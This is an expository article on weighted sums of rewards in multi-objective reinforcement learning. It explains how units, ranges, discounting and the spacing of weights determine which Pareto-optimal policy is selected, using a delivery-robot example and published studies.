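# What the weights in a weighted sum of rewards mean: scaling, normalization and sensitivity

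## Weighted sums of rewards and two ways to read a weight

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to make the total reward as large as possible. One number is enough for some tasks. A trading program, for example, can use its profit as the reward. But designers often care about several things. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a power plant, whose operator wants plenty of electricity, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Each of these is an objective, and each can have its own reward signal.

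A common way to train an agent on several objectives is to multiply each reward by a number, called its weight, and add the results. Developers of language models do this too. *SAW* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, lists correctness, formatting and safety as typical terms in the sum and describes fixed weights as standard practice.

Each weight in a weighted sum of rewards multiplies a quantity that has units and a range, and the resulting policy depends on those as much as on the weight. A designer who uses weights to express priorities can therefore easily choose a weight that means something quite different from what they intended.

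### Returns, weights and the Pareto front

Call the list of total rewards that a policy earns on average, one entry per objective, its return vector. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it as an expected discounted sum. Written out term by term, it is

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

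Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the list of rewards at the first step, $\mathbf{r}_2$ is the list at the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all randomness while the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a task with a fixed end, such as a work shift, one can leave out the discount, and the return is then the sum of the rewards over the shift.

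The weighted sum, or linear scalarization, turns this list into one score:

$$V_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = w_1 V_1^{\pi} + w_2 V_2^{\pi} + \dots + w_n V_n^{\pi}$$

By convention, the weights are positive and add up to 1. Making them add up to 1 doesn't rule out any ranking of the policies, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Only the ratios between weights matter, so with two objectives there is one number to choose.

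Weighted sums are popular in large part because weighting the rewards at every step and then adding them up gives the same result as adding up each objective separately and weighting the totals at the end. As Roijers and colleagues point out, this turns a problem with several objectives into an ordinary problem with one reward, so standard training methods apply.

Some policies can be compared without weights. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors that no other policy dominates, so any gain on one objective means a loss on another. A policy that maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights lies on this front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026)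 restates this classical result.

### A delivery robot with five policies

An imaginary delivery robot can follow any of five policies, which differ in how many parcels it delivers per shift and how much energy it uses.

| Policy | Parcels per shift | Energy (kWh) | Extra parcels per extra kWh, against the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 | – |
| B | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 4 | 5 |
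| D | 44 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 45 | 9 | 1/3 |

The energy reward is the negative of the energy used, so the return vector of policy C is (40, −4). All five policies are on the Pareto front because any policy that delivers more also uses more energy.

The last column shows the marginal rates. Going from B to C takes 2 more kWh and adds 10 parcels, or 5 parcels per kWh. Going from D to E takes 3 more kWh and adds one parcel. Wall and MacKenzie (2015), in *Multiple Objective Decision Making*, a textbook chapter on defence purchases, recommend this kind of comparison between neighbouring options. The decision maker asks whether the gain from each step is worth the extra cost, and stops at the option from which no step looks worth taking.

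### The exchange-rate reading

Write $w_p$ for the weight on parcels and $w_e$ for the weight on energy. The robot's score is $w_p \times \text{parcels} - w_e \times \text{kWh}$. Dividing by $w_p$ does not change the ranking, and leaves

$$\text{parcels} - \lambda \times \text{kWh}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{w_e}{w_p}$$

On this reading, the ratio $\lambda$ of the two weights is the number of parcels the designer is willing to give up to save one kilowatt-hour.

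A designer who values a kilowatt-hour at between 2 and 5 parcels wants policy C. Moving from B to C adds 5 parcels per extra kilowatt-hour, which is more than the energy is worth to her, but moving from C to D adds only 2, which is less. If she values a kilowatt-hour at 3 parcels, policies A to E score 7, 24, 28, 26 and 18, so C scores highest.

That exchange rate corresponds to weights of 0.25 on parcels and 0.75 on energy. The energy weight is larger because a kilowatt-hour is a large unit compared with a parcel, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the designer cares three times as much about energy as about deliveries. Under policy C, deliveries add 10 points to the score (40 × 0.25) and energy subtracts 3 (4 × 0.75).

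The formal definitions in the field support the exchange-rate reading. Roijers and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. In their example, a mine yields several minerals. The returns are kilograms of each mineral, the weights are prices per kilogram, and the weighted sum is the money from selling them all. Hayes and colleagues also give goods on an open market as a case where a linear sum is normally appropriate. Decision analysts, who study how people choose between options with several attributes, call the same quantity a value trade-off. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines it as the gain on one objective that makes up for a given loss on another.

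This reading assumes that a kilowatt-hour is worth the same number of parcels however much energy the robot has already used. That is reasonable for electricity from the grid but doubtful for a battery that runs flat at 5 kWh. The assumption also means that a weighted sum can miss a policy somebody would want. Suppose the robot had a sixth policy with 33 parcels for 3 kWh. No policy in the table dominates it, but it beats B only if a kilowatt-hour is worth less than 3 parcels and beats C only if a kilowatt-hour is worth more than 7, so no weight makes it the best choice. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who prefers a mixed site for the sake of clients with different interests, although no set of mineral prices would select it. If the designer cares only about averages, alternating between B and C is a partial solution, because it averages 35 parcels for 3 kWh, two more than the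 sixth policy for the same energy.

### The importance reading

People also describe weights as unitless degrees of importance, and often the same people use both descriptions. Roijers and colleagues introduce a weight as a measure of an objective's "relative importance" a few pages before they define it as a contribution per unit. The same phrase appears in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) and in *QoS-aware State-Augmented Learnable Algorithm for Wireless Coexistence Parameter Management* (2025), a paper on sharing radio spectrum. This is harmless as loose talk, but it causes problems when a designer picks a number based on how important an objective feels and puts it directly into the sum.

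Suppose the robot's owner says that energy matters 50% and deliveries matter 50%. This could favor any of three policies, depending on the units and on what he means. With equal weights on parcels and kilowatt-hours, one kilowatt-hour counts as much as one parcel, and D scores highest. If the meter reports watt-hours instead, equal weights make one kilowatt-hour count as much as a thousand parcels, and A scores highest. Or he may mean that the full range of energy use, from 1 to 9 kWh, matters as much to him as the full range of deliveries, from 10 to 45 parcels. Then one kilowatt-hour counts as much as about 4.4 parcels (35/8), and C scores highest.

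His statement fits all three policies equally well, so whoever set up the energy meter ends up choosing among them for him.

Grouping objectives raises a similar problem. Wall and MacKenzie discuss the purchase of a radar with six measures of quality, one for availability, three for performance and two for ease of operation. If the buyer says everything is equally important and means the six measures, availability gets a weight of 1/6 and performance as a whole gets 1/2, three times as much. If he means the three headings, availability and performance each get 1/3.

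It can still be useful to describe weights in terms of importance. Wall and MacKenzie use the term "importance weights", but they first convert every measure to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), partly because a switch from kilometres to metres could otherwise change the answer. The ratio of two weights is then exactly the importance of going from worst to best on one measure relative to doing so on the other. This is the owner's third interpretation above, which worked out to 4.4 parcels per kilowatt-hour. Importance weights are therefore another way to write exchange rates, but they are incomplete unless the range of each measure is stated.

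Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, observes that people readily say health is more important than money without paying much attention to how much of each is at stake. Language models can make the same mistake when they write optimization models. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues errors in such models and includes the confusion of importance weights with conversion coefficients, as in a sum that adds money to tons of emissions with equal weights.

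### What designers use weights for

How much a wrong reading costs depends on what the weights are for.

Sometimes a designer who knows what she wants, or thinks she does, writes down the weights, trains once and deploys the result. The choice of policy then depends entirely on the exchange rate those weights set, because nobody will see the alternatives. Hayes and colleagues give the example of wind farms, where engineers often use a weighted sum of power output and mechanical load and rely on the operators' expertise for the coefficients, although the link between the controls and later maintenance costs is complex. Roijers and colleagues caution that setting weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual options.

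A sweep avoids that difficulty. The designer tries many weight settings and chooses from the resulting policies. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes approximating the front by solving many single-reward problems. It takes less computation to train one policy that takes the weights as an input, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues did before running the agent under 30 equally spaced settings. No single weight needs to mean anything in a sweep, since the robot's owner can choose directly between "40 parcels, 4 kWh" and "44 parcels, 6 kWh". The settings do need to reach all the policies worth seeing. A weight can still be read as an exchange rate when the final policy is chosen. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport system that pays for pollution with tradable credits, where planners compute the set of policies in advance and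 use the day's credit price to select one.

Designers can also set the weights by tuning. The designer guesses some weights, trains the agent, watches it, then changes the weights and trains again until the behaviour looks right. This seems to be common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications on self-driving whose authors described their process in correspondence. In all eight cases, they had started from a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues call the procedure semi-blind, because the designer sees only the few policies she happens to try, and an acceptable one can be far from the best. They cite work on a clutch that has to engage quickly and with little loss of torque. An initial study got acceptable results from one reward function, and a later study that compared several ways of combining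 the two aims found better policies.

Tuning by feel is also hard because outcomes do not change in proportion to weights. Hayes and colleagues note that someone who wants twice the power from a plant cannot get it just by doubling the reward for power. In the robot example, if the weights make a kilowatt-hour worth 3 parcels, doubling the weight on parcels makes it worth 1.5, and the best policy changes from C to D, which delivers 10% more parcels. If the designer had started at 4.5 parcels, doubling the weight would have changed nothing, because C is also the best policy at 2.25. A tuned weight mostly reflects where the designer stopped tuning, so it would be a mistake to infer her priorities from it.

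### Where the evidence comes from

Many facts about weights follow from arithmetic. Given the return vectors of the available policies, one can calculate exactly which weights select which policy and what a change of units does. These results hold for any training method that finds the best policy, but they do not establish how large the effects are in real tasks or whether training finds the best policy.

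Raising the weight on an objective does not always raise the return a trained agent earns on it. In theory, if the other weights keep their proportions, a higher weight can never make the best policy earn less on that objective. De las Heras Molins and colleagues checked trained agents for this with a rank correlation between weight and return, which is 1 when the two rise together and −1 when one falls as the other rises. In a version of the game Snake, the correlation for one of the three objectives was −0.655. They suggest the reward design, the training process or the game's structure as possible causes. Only training experiments can reveal such failures, though each experiment covers only a few tasks and algorithms.

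Experiments with human subjects examine what people mean when they state a weight. Psychologists and decision analysts can change the range of an attribute and see whether the stated weight changes with it, as it should on the exchange-rate reading. The subjects typically compare job offers or purchases, so applying the results to engineers who write reward functions is an inference.

Audits of published reward functions come closest to actual practice, since the auditor can compute exchange rates from what a designer wrote down. But they depend on disclosure, which is poor. Of the ten self-driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* focuses on, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the other nine, the auditors had to write to the authors.

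## How units, ranges and time scales change what a weight buys

If a designer changes the unit of a reward, as when the delivery robot's meter switches to watt-hours, she also has to change the weights to keep the same policy. She can calculate the correction with a line of algebra.

### The rescaling rule

Suppose a designer multiplies the reward for objective $k$ by a positive constant $c$. Every policy's return on that objective becomes $c$ times what it was. Dividing the weight by $c$ cancels the change:

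$$\frac{w_k}{c}\,\left(c\,V_k^{\pi}\right) = w_k V_k^{\pi}$$

Every policy keeps its old score, so the best policy stays the same. The weights no longer add up to 1, but dividing all of them by their total fixes that.

The robot's weights of 0.5 on parcels and 0.5 on energy select D when energy is measured in kilowatt-hours. After a switch to watt-hours, $c$ is 1,000 and the energy weight has to fall to 0.0005. Dividing both weights by their new total of 0.5005 gives about 0.999 on parcels and 0.001 on energy. These weights express the same exchange rate as before, one parcel per kilowatt-hour, even though they seem to give energy almost no importance.

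If the designer leaves both weights at 0.5, the highest-scoring policy depends on the energy unit. In kilowatt-hours, policies A to E score 9, 28, 36, 38 and 36 (omitting the common factor of 0.5), so D wins. In megajoules, at 3.6 per kilowatt-hour, they score 6.4, 22.8, 25.6, 22.4 and 12.6, so C wins. In watt-hours, A wins with −990, followed by B with −1,970, and the others score lower still.

The same dependence shows up in the threshold weights, the weights at which two policies score equally and the best policy changes. If moving from one policy to the next adds $\Delta p$ parcels and uses $\Delta e$ more energy, the two tie when the weight on parcels is

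$$w_p = \frac{\Delta e}{\Delta p + \Delta e}$$

From B to C, for example, the robot delivers 10 more parcels and uses 2 more kWh, so the threshold is 2/12, or 0.167. If energy is measured in watt-hours, the threshold is 2,000/2,010, or 0.995.

| Energy unit | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to E | Best policy at 0.5 and 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kilowatt-hours | 0.048 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.75 | D |
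| Megajoules | 0.153 | 0.419 | 0.643 | 0.915 | C |
| Watt-hours | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | A |

A weight of 0.9 on parcels selects policy E when energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, D when it is in megajoules, and A, the policy with the fewest deliveries, when it is in watt-hours. A high weight on parcels therefore doesn't guarantee a strong preference for deliveries, and an engineer who copies weights from another system needs to copy the units too.

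The corrections can be very large. The Fields Institute's optimization exercise *Industrial Workshop Problem2* gives a finance example with two objectives, the variance of an investment's return, of order 0.01, and the trading cost, of order 10,000. If the two matter equally to the decision maker, the weight on variance has to be a million times the weight on cost. *The Weights can be Harmful* (2022), which compares search methods for software-engineering problems, found that the performance of weighted search without normalization depended heavily on the scale of the objectives.

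The rule covers only changes that multiply a reward by a constant. Adding the same constant to every policy's return needs no correction, because it shifts all the scores equally. But no weight can correct for a nonlinear change of scale. Suppose the designer also wants a quiet robot. One policy makes a steady 60 decibels, while another spends half its time at 40 decibels and half at 70. The second has the lower average in decibels, 55 against 60. But decibels are logarithmic, and 70 decibels is ten times the sound power of 60, so the second policy's average sound power is about five times the first's. The choice of scale therefore determines which policy counts as quieter, whatever the weight.

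### Attainable range

The policy depends on more than the weights and units. In *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, Marler and Arora (2010) observed that engineers had published many applications of weighted sums but little comprehensive discussion of what the weights mean. They examined how the weights relate to the user's preferences, the Pareto front and the values of the objectives, and identified which factors determine the solution that a given set of weights yields. They found fundamental deficiencies in the method as a way of stating preferences in advance, and offered guidelines to help users avoid applying it blindly.

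The robot example shows why the front matters as well as the units. Suppose the designer adds a third objective, the percentage of parcels that arrive undamaged, and gives all three objectives the same weight. Every policy gets between 99.0% and 99.2% of its parcels through undamaged. Again leaving out the common weight, this objective contributes about 99 points to each policy's score, while deliveries and energy together contribute 38 points to D's score and less to the others', so it makes up more than two thirds of each total. But it differs by at most 0.2 points between policies, and D leads C and E by 2 points on the other two objectives, so adding it cannot change the choice.

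In general, objective $k$ can add at most

$$w_k R_k, \qquad R_k = \max_{\pi} V_k^{\pi} - \min_{\pi} V_k^{\pi}$$

to the difference between two policies' scores, where $R_k$ is its range over the available policies. If every policy does equally well, the range is zero and no weight makes any difference. If the range is small but not zero, a large enough weight can still make the objective decisive. For the undamaged percentage to overturn D's lead, its weight would have to be more than ten times each of the others, and one of D's close rivals would have to do better on it.

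A change of units multiplies the range, but the range can also change while the units stay the same. Suppose the designer values a kilowatt-hour at 3 parcels. Over all five policies, deliveries vary by 35 parcels and energy by 8 kWh, which is worth 24 parcels to her. Judged by these ranges, energy matters about 0.69 times as much as deliveries. If she then installs a smaller battery that rules out D and E, deliveries vary by 30 parcels and energy by only 3 kWh, worth 9 parcels, so energy matters 0.3 times as much. Her exchange rate and weights are the same, and C is still the best policy, but if she had described the weights as degrees of importance, she would now have to change that description.

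A single weight is hard to interpret because it reflects both an objective's scale and its importance. O'Reilly's *Preference Weights*, an extract from a decision analysis textbook, says that weights account for the different ranges of the measures and express how important those ranges are to the decision maker. *A bi-objective optimization model to plan vaccination campaigns* (2023) likewise says that the right weight depends on the objective's importance and on a scaling factor.

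Some engineers keep the two apart. *A bi-objective optimization framework for three-dimensional road alignment design* (2016) starts with weights supplied by the user, $v_k$, for two costs of a road. It then computes the weights that go into the sum as

$$w_k = \frac{v_k}{R_k}$$

with the ranges taken over the Pareto front. A user can then change $v_k$ to express a priority without thinking about the size of the costs.

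The finance example divided each objective by its typical size, which can differ greatly from its range. If every available portfolio had trading costs between 10,000 and 10,100, dividing by 10,000 would leave cost varying by only 0.01. If variance ran from 0.005 to 0.015, dividing by 0.01 would leave it varying by 1. Variance could then affect the choice 100 times as much as cost, even though the two objectives were meant to be "equally important".

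### Discounting and the number of steps

Rewards arrive over time, so the discount factor and the number of steps also affect how much each objective counts.

Suppose a designer gives the robot a bonus of 1 for completing a delivery and a penalty of 0.01 for each step it takes, with a discount factor of 0.99. The bonus looks a hundred times as large as the penalty. But a penalty of 0.01 at every step, if the robot never arrives, totals

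$$0.01\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1$$

A bonus that arrives after 200 steps is worth $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. The penalties along the way total about 0.87, so the successful trip has a return of −0.73. The bonus outweighs the penalties only if the robot arrives in fewer than 69 steps, compared with fewer than 100 without discounting. A designer who changes the discount factor to make training more stable can therefore change how much speed matters relative to success, without changing either reward in the code.

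A single correction to the weights can't generally undo this, because the multiplier depends on when the policy earns the bonus. The bonus keeps 61% of its value if it arrives after 50 steps and 13% if it arrives after 200. The rescaling rule applies only when the timing is the same under every policy.

Even then, the effect is easy to miss. Suppose the robot makes the same number of 100-step trips under all five policies, and the policies differ only in how many parcels it carries. It uses energy evenly throughout each trip and delivers the parcels at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the energy counts on average at 63% of its value and the parcels at 37%, measured from the start of the trip. If the designer sets the weights so that a kilowatt-hour counts as much as 3 parcels, discounting raises that to about 5.2 parcels. Moving from B to C gains only 5 parcels per extra kilowatt-hour,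 so training selects B, although she wanted C. To get the ratio she intended, she would have to divide the energy weight by about 1.7.

The length of a step also acts as a unit. Suppose the robot's energy reward is minus the current power draw in kilowatts, read once per step, and there is no discounting. With hourly readings, the size of the sum approximates the energy use in kilowatt-hours. Reading the meter every minute makes it 60 times larger but doesn't change the parcel reward, which the robot earns once per parcel. At equal weights, D therefore has the highest weighted sum with hourly readings, but A does with readings every minute. Multiplying each power reading by the length of the step would remove the problem.

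Changing the step length also changes the effect of the discount factor. If each step used to take a second and now takes a tenth of a second, a delivery after 200 seconds comes after 2,000 steps instead of 200. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted bonus falls from 0.13 to about two billionths. To keep the old discounting per second, the designer has to change the factor to $0.99^{1/10}$, or about 0.999, and also divide any fixed penalty per step by 10. Readers therefore need both the discount factor and the time step to work out the exchange rates in a published reward function.

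Adding a constant to every policy's total return is harmless, but adding it to the reward at every step is harmless only if all episodes last equally long. Otherwise, the agent can collect more of a positive constant by prolonging the episode, or less of a negative one by ending it early. The designer has then added episode length as an objective, perhaps without meaning to.

### Rewards learned from human comparisons

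For parcels and energy, the designer can at least look up the units. Many systems instead learn a reward from people who compare two examples of behaviour and choose the better one. The usual statistical model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each example a score $u$ and sets the probability that a person prefers the first example to

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}$$

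Only the gap between the scores appears in the formula, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the predictions. Doubling them does, because a gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring example 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The comparisons therefore fix a scale, but its unit reflects how consistently people choose the same example and has no natural connection to parcels, money or importance.

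This matters when a designer adds two learned rewards. Suppose one panel watches clips of a robot and judges how carefully it handles parcels, while another judges how considerate it is to pedestrians. For one pair of clips, 73% of the first panel prefer clip 1 and 95% of the second panel prefer clip 2, so the learned gaps are about 1 and about 3. With equal weights, clip 2's total is higher by about 2 because the second panel agreed more. Its members may have agreed because the difference was large, or only because it was easy to see. If a panel were unanimous about every pair, no finite gap would fit the data best, and the size of the learned reward would depend on when training stopped or on how strongly the training method penalized large scores.

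Another problem is how to recover a separate reward for each objective when one expert judges them all at once. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* studies this for an expert who compares two examples and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect.

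In the paper's model, the expert's answer depends on the sum of the gaps across objectives and on how unequal the gaps are. A large sum makes a clear preference likely. Very unequal gaps make "incomparable" likely, to a degree set by a number called the conflict sensitivity. With two objectives, the true utilities are $u_1 = m + h$ and $u_2 = m - h$, where $m$ is their average and $h$ is the conflict part. Halving $h$ and doubling the conflict sensitivity leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so the learner can't infer both from any amount of data and has to guess the sensitivity. The learned conflict part is then $c$ times the true one, where $c$ is the expert's true sensitivity divided by the guess.

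Putting a weight $w$ on the first learned reward and $1-w$ on the other gives

$$w(m + ch) + (1-w)(m - ch) = m + c\,(2w - 1)\,h$$

This is the score that the true utilities would give with a weight on the first objective of

$$\tilde{w} = 0.5 + c\,(w - 0.5)$$

If $c$ is 0.4, for example, a weight of 0.9 on the learned reward acts like a weight of 0.66 on the true one. A designer who sweeps the learned weights from 0 to 1 covers only true weights from 0.3 to 0.7. If the expert values a kilowatt-hour at one parcel, so that the true utilities are parcels and minus kilowatt-hours, the sweep would find C and D but never A, B or E. The designer also can't tell from the answers alone which learned reward matches which true one, since swapping the learned rewards doesn't change any of the probabilities.

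Guessing the sensitivity too low is worse, because $c$ is then greater than 1. If $c$ is 2, a weight of 0.9 acts like 1.3 on one objective and −0.3 on the other, so the agent earns reward for wasting energy. The paper avoids this by guessing at least as high as the true sensitivity, which makes the sweep narrower.

Equal weights are safe in every case, because with $w = 0.5$ the conflict part drops out and the agent maximizes $m$, the expert's overall judgement. A 50–50 weighting here therefore means using the expert's exchange rate between the objectives, which the learned rewards already contain.

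With three or more objectives, the answers leave infinitely many possibilities open even if the learner guesses the sensitivity correctly. The learned rewards can be mixtures of the true ones, rotated around the equal-weight direction. In one such case with three objectives, putting all the weight on the first learned reward amounts to weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 on the true objectives, so the agent is rewarded for doing worse on the one objective the designer thinks she has selected. The paper proves that the resulting policy is still on the true Pareto front if the weights are close enough to equal. For three objectives, it also bounds the loss when the weights are less equal. If all the weight is on one learned reward and the sensitivity guess is correct, no other policy can be better on all three true objectives by more than a quarter of the largest objective's range.

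These theorems apply to an idealized expert whose utilities are linear in known features and who answers exactly as the model predicts. Real answers may fit the model less well. Asking about each objective separately would prevent the mixing, because each learned reward would then belong to a known question. The designer would still have to decide how one panel's unit compares with another's.

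## Why evenly spaced weights cover the front unevenly

The policies a sweep finds depend on how the designer spaces the weights. The simplest choice is even spacing. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), a paper on scheduling power plants, gives the example of eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and warns that the resulting points may be unevenly spaced along the front. For a smooth front with two objectives, one can calculate how uneven the spacing will be.

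### The spacing law

Suppose the agent can reach every point on a smooth curve $f_2 = g(f_1)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the returns on two objectives. The curve slopes downward, because a gain on one objective costs something on the other, and it bulges outward, so $g''$ is negative. With a weight of $w$ on the first objective, the best point maximizes

$$w f_1 + (1-w)\,g(f_1)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

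$$g'(f_1) = -\frac{w}{1-w}$$

All return vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with this slope, and the best policy is at the point where the highest such line touches the front. As *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains, changing the weights changes the slope of the line, which moves the point of contact. To find out how fast it moves, differentiate both sides with respect to $w$:

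$$g''(f_1)\,\frac{df_1}{dw} = -\frac{1}{(1-w)^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{df_1}{dw} = \frac{1}{(1-w)^2\,|g''(f_1)|}$$

Where the front bends sharply, $|g''|$ is large and the point hardly moves as the weight changes, so evenly spaced weights produce many similar policies. Where the front is nearly straight, $|g''|$ is close to zero and a small change in the weight moves the point a long way, so the sweep leaves a gap.

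This formula tracks only the first objective. For the distance $s$ along the front, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{ds}{dw} = \frac{1}{\kappa\,\left[w^2 + (1-w)^2\right]}$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature, the angle in radians by which the front turns per unit of length. The bracket is always between 0.5 and 1, so it can change the speed by a factor of two at most. Any further unevenness comes from the shape of the front. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, call this rate the traversal speed, and they compare the weight to a dial that drags a point along the front, quickly in some places and slowly in others.

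### A quarter circle, before and after a change of units

On a quarter-circle front with $f_1 = \cos\theta$ and $f_2 = \sin\theta$, the best point for weight $w$ satisfies $\tan\theta = (1-w)/w$.

Suppose the designer measures the first objective in a unit one tenth the size, which makes every value of $f_1$ ten times as large. The policies are the same, so each can keep its old angle as a label, but the best policy is now the one at $\tan\theta = (1-w)/(10w)$.

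| Weight on the first objective | Best policy on the circle | Best policy after the stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90° | 90° |
| 0.25 | 71.6° | 16.7° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 5.7° |
| 0.75 | 18.4° | 1.9° |
| 1 | 0° | 0° |

On the circle, neighbouring policies are 18 to 27 degrees apart, which is fairly even because a circle has the same curvature everywhere. After the stretch, the first two policies are 73 degrees apart out of a total of 90, and three of the five weights select policies within 6 degrees of one end. To recover the original five policies, the designer has to apply the rescaling rule, which gives weights of 0, 0.032, 0.091, 0.231 and 1.

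### A finite set of policies

The delivery robot has only five policies, so its front consists of corners joined by straight lines. The front changes direction abruptly at a corner, so an interval of weights selects the same policy. Its direction is constant along a straight line, so the best policy switches from one end of the line to the other at a single threshold weight.

Each policy's interval of weights lies between the thresholds it shares with its two neighbours. A threshold is at $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the number of extra parcels per extra unit of energy, so the thresholds are well spread out when the values of $m$ are around 1. When energy is measured in watt-hours, every $m$ is far below 1, so every threshold is close to 1.

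| Policy | Interval (kWh) | Hits from 11 even weights | Interval (Wh) | Hits from 11 | Hits from 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 to 0.048 | 1 | 0 to 0.9804 | 10 | 99 |
| B | 0.048 to 0.167 | 1 | 0.9804 to 0.9950 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.167 to 0.333 | 2 | 0.9950 to 0.9980 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.333 to 0.75 | 4 | 0.9980 to 0.9997 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.75 to 1 | 3 | 0.9997 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

In kilowatt-hours, eleven runs find all five policies, but in watt-hours, ten of the eleven produce A and the last produces E. A designer who saw only the watt-hour results might conclude that the robot has no policy between 10 parcels and 45. Going from 11 runs to 101 would add only B. She would find all five with 1,001 evenly spaced weights, but most of them would still produce A.

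The number of hits is also a poor guide to which policy is safe to choose. D's wins at four of the eleven settings don't show that it is robust, because it wins at none of them when energy is measured in watt-hours.

Some policies, such as the robot's possible sixth policy with 33 parcels for 3 kWh, have no interval at all, so a finer sweep can't find them. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) argue geometrically that weighted sums reach all parts of a front only if it is convex, which for rewards means that it bulges outward. Conversely, Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, restate a theorem that in a convex problem every Pareto-optimal solution is optimal for some choice of weights. An evenly spaced sweep may still miss those weights.

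### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers have seen this in Deep Sea Treasure, a popular test problem for agents with several objectives. The agent starts in the upper left corner of an 11 by 10 grid and moves one square at a time. The grid contains ten treasures, and those farther away are worth more. Each step subtracts one point from the time objective, and the episode ends when the agent picks up a treasure. The front has ten points.

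Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, trained agents on this task with 101 evenly spaced weights. Every run ended at a point on the front, and all but three reached the best policy for their weight. Together, the runs reached only eight of the front's ten points.

If a point is best over an interval of weights wider than 0.01, at least one of the 101 weights lies inside it. Each of the two missing points must therefore have had a narrower interval, or one in which training failed at every weight tried. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say in a footnote that they would expect a more strategic choice of weights to find all ten points.

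That should work if each treasure is strictly the best choice at some weight. But if a treasure lies exactly on the straight line between its two neighbours, it ties with both at one weight, and one of them scores higher at every other weight. Even at the weight where they tie, the agent could collect any of the three. Whether this happens depends on the exact values of the treasures.

### Methods that place points on the front

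Engineers have developed methods that control the spacing more directly. One of them, normal-boundary intersection, replaces weights with positions on a line:

1. Optimize each objective separately, which gives the two ends of the front.
2. Draw a straight line between these ends and mark evenly spaced points on it.
3. From each mark, search perpendicular to the line, in the direction of better outcomes, until no further improvement is possible.

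On the quarter circle with five marks, this gives policies at 90, 65.7, 45, 24.3 and 0 degrees. The gaps range from 20.7 to 24.3 degrees, which is more even than with evenly spaced weights.

Das and Dennis introduced the method in a 1998 paper. They proved that it doesn't depend on the relative scales of the objectives and that evenly spaced settings give evenly distributed points, which they say weighted sums don't do. Stretching one axis changes which direction is perpendicular, so to keep the third step independent of scale, either the search direction has to stretch along with the axes or the designer has to put the objectives on a common scale first.

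Another method, adaptive weighted sum, starts with an ordinary sweep and then fills the gaps. It first rescales the objectives, runs a few evenly spaced weights and deletes near-duplicates. It then measures the length $l_i$ of each segment between neighbouring points and compares it with the average length $l_{\text{avg}}$. The number of further steps in a segment is

$$n_i = \text{round}\left(C\,\frac{l_i}{l_{\text{avg}}}\right)$$

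where $C$ is a constant. Segments with $n_i$ of 1 or less need no more work. In the others, the method runs a new weighted sum with added constraints that keep the solution away from both ends of the segment. It repeats this until every segment is short enough.

Constraints also let a weighted sum find policies that no weights would select without them. To fill the gap between B and C, the designer of the delivery robot could require at least 31 parcels and at most 3.5 kWh. B delivers too few parcels and C uses too much energy, but the sixth policy meets both requirements, so any weights would now select it.

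*Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, an MIT lecture by Alfaris, compares evenly spaced weights, adaptive weighted sum and normal-boundary intersection on a smooth convex front, with 17 solutions each. The variance of the segment lengths was 266 × 10⁻⁴ for evenly spaced weights, 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for adaptive weighted sum and 0.23 × 10⁻⁴ for normal-boundary intersection. The last two methods spaced the solutions more evenly but took 3.83 and 2.43 seconds respectively, compared with 1.71 seconds for evenly spaced weights.

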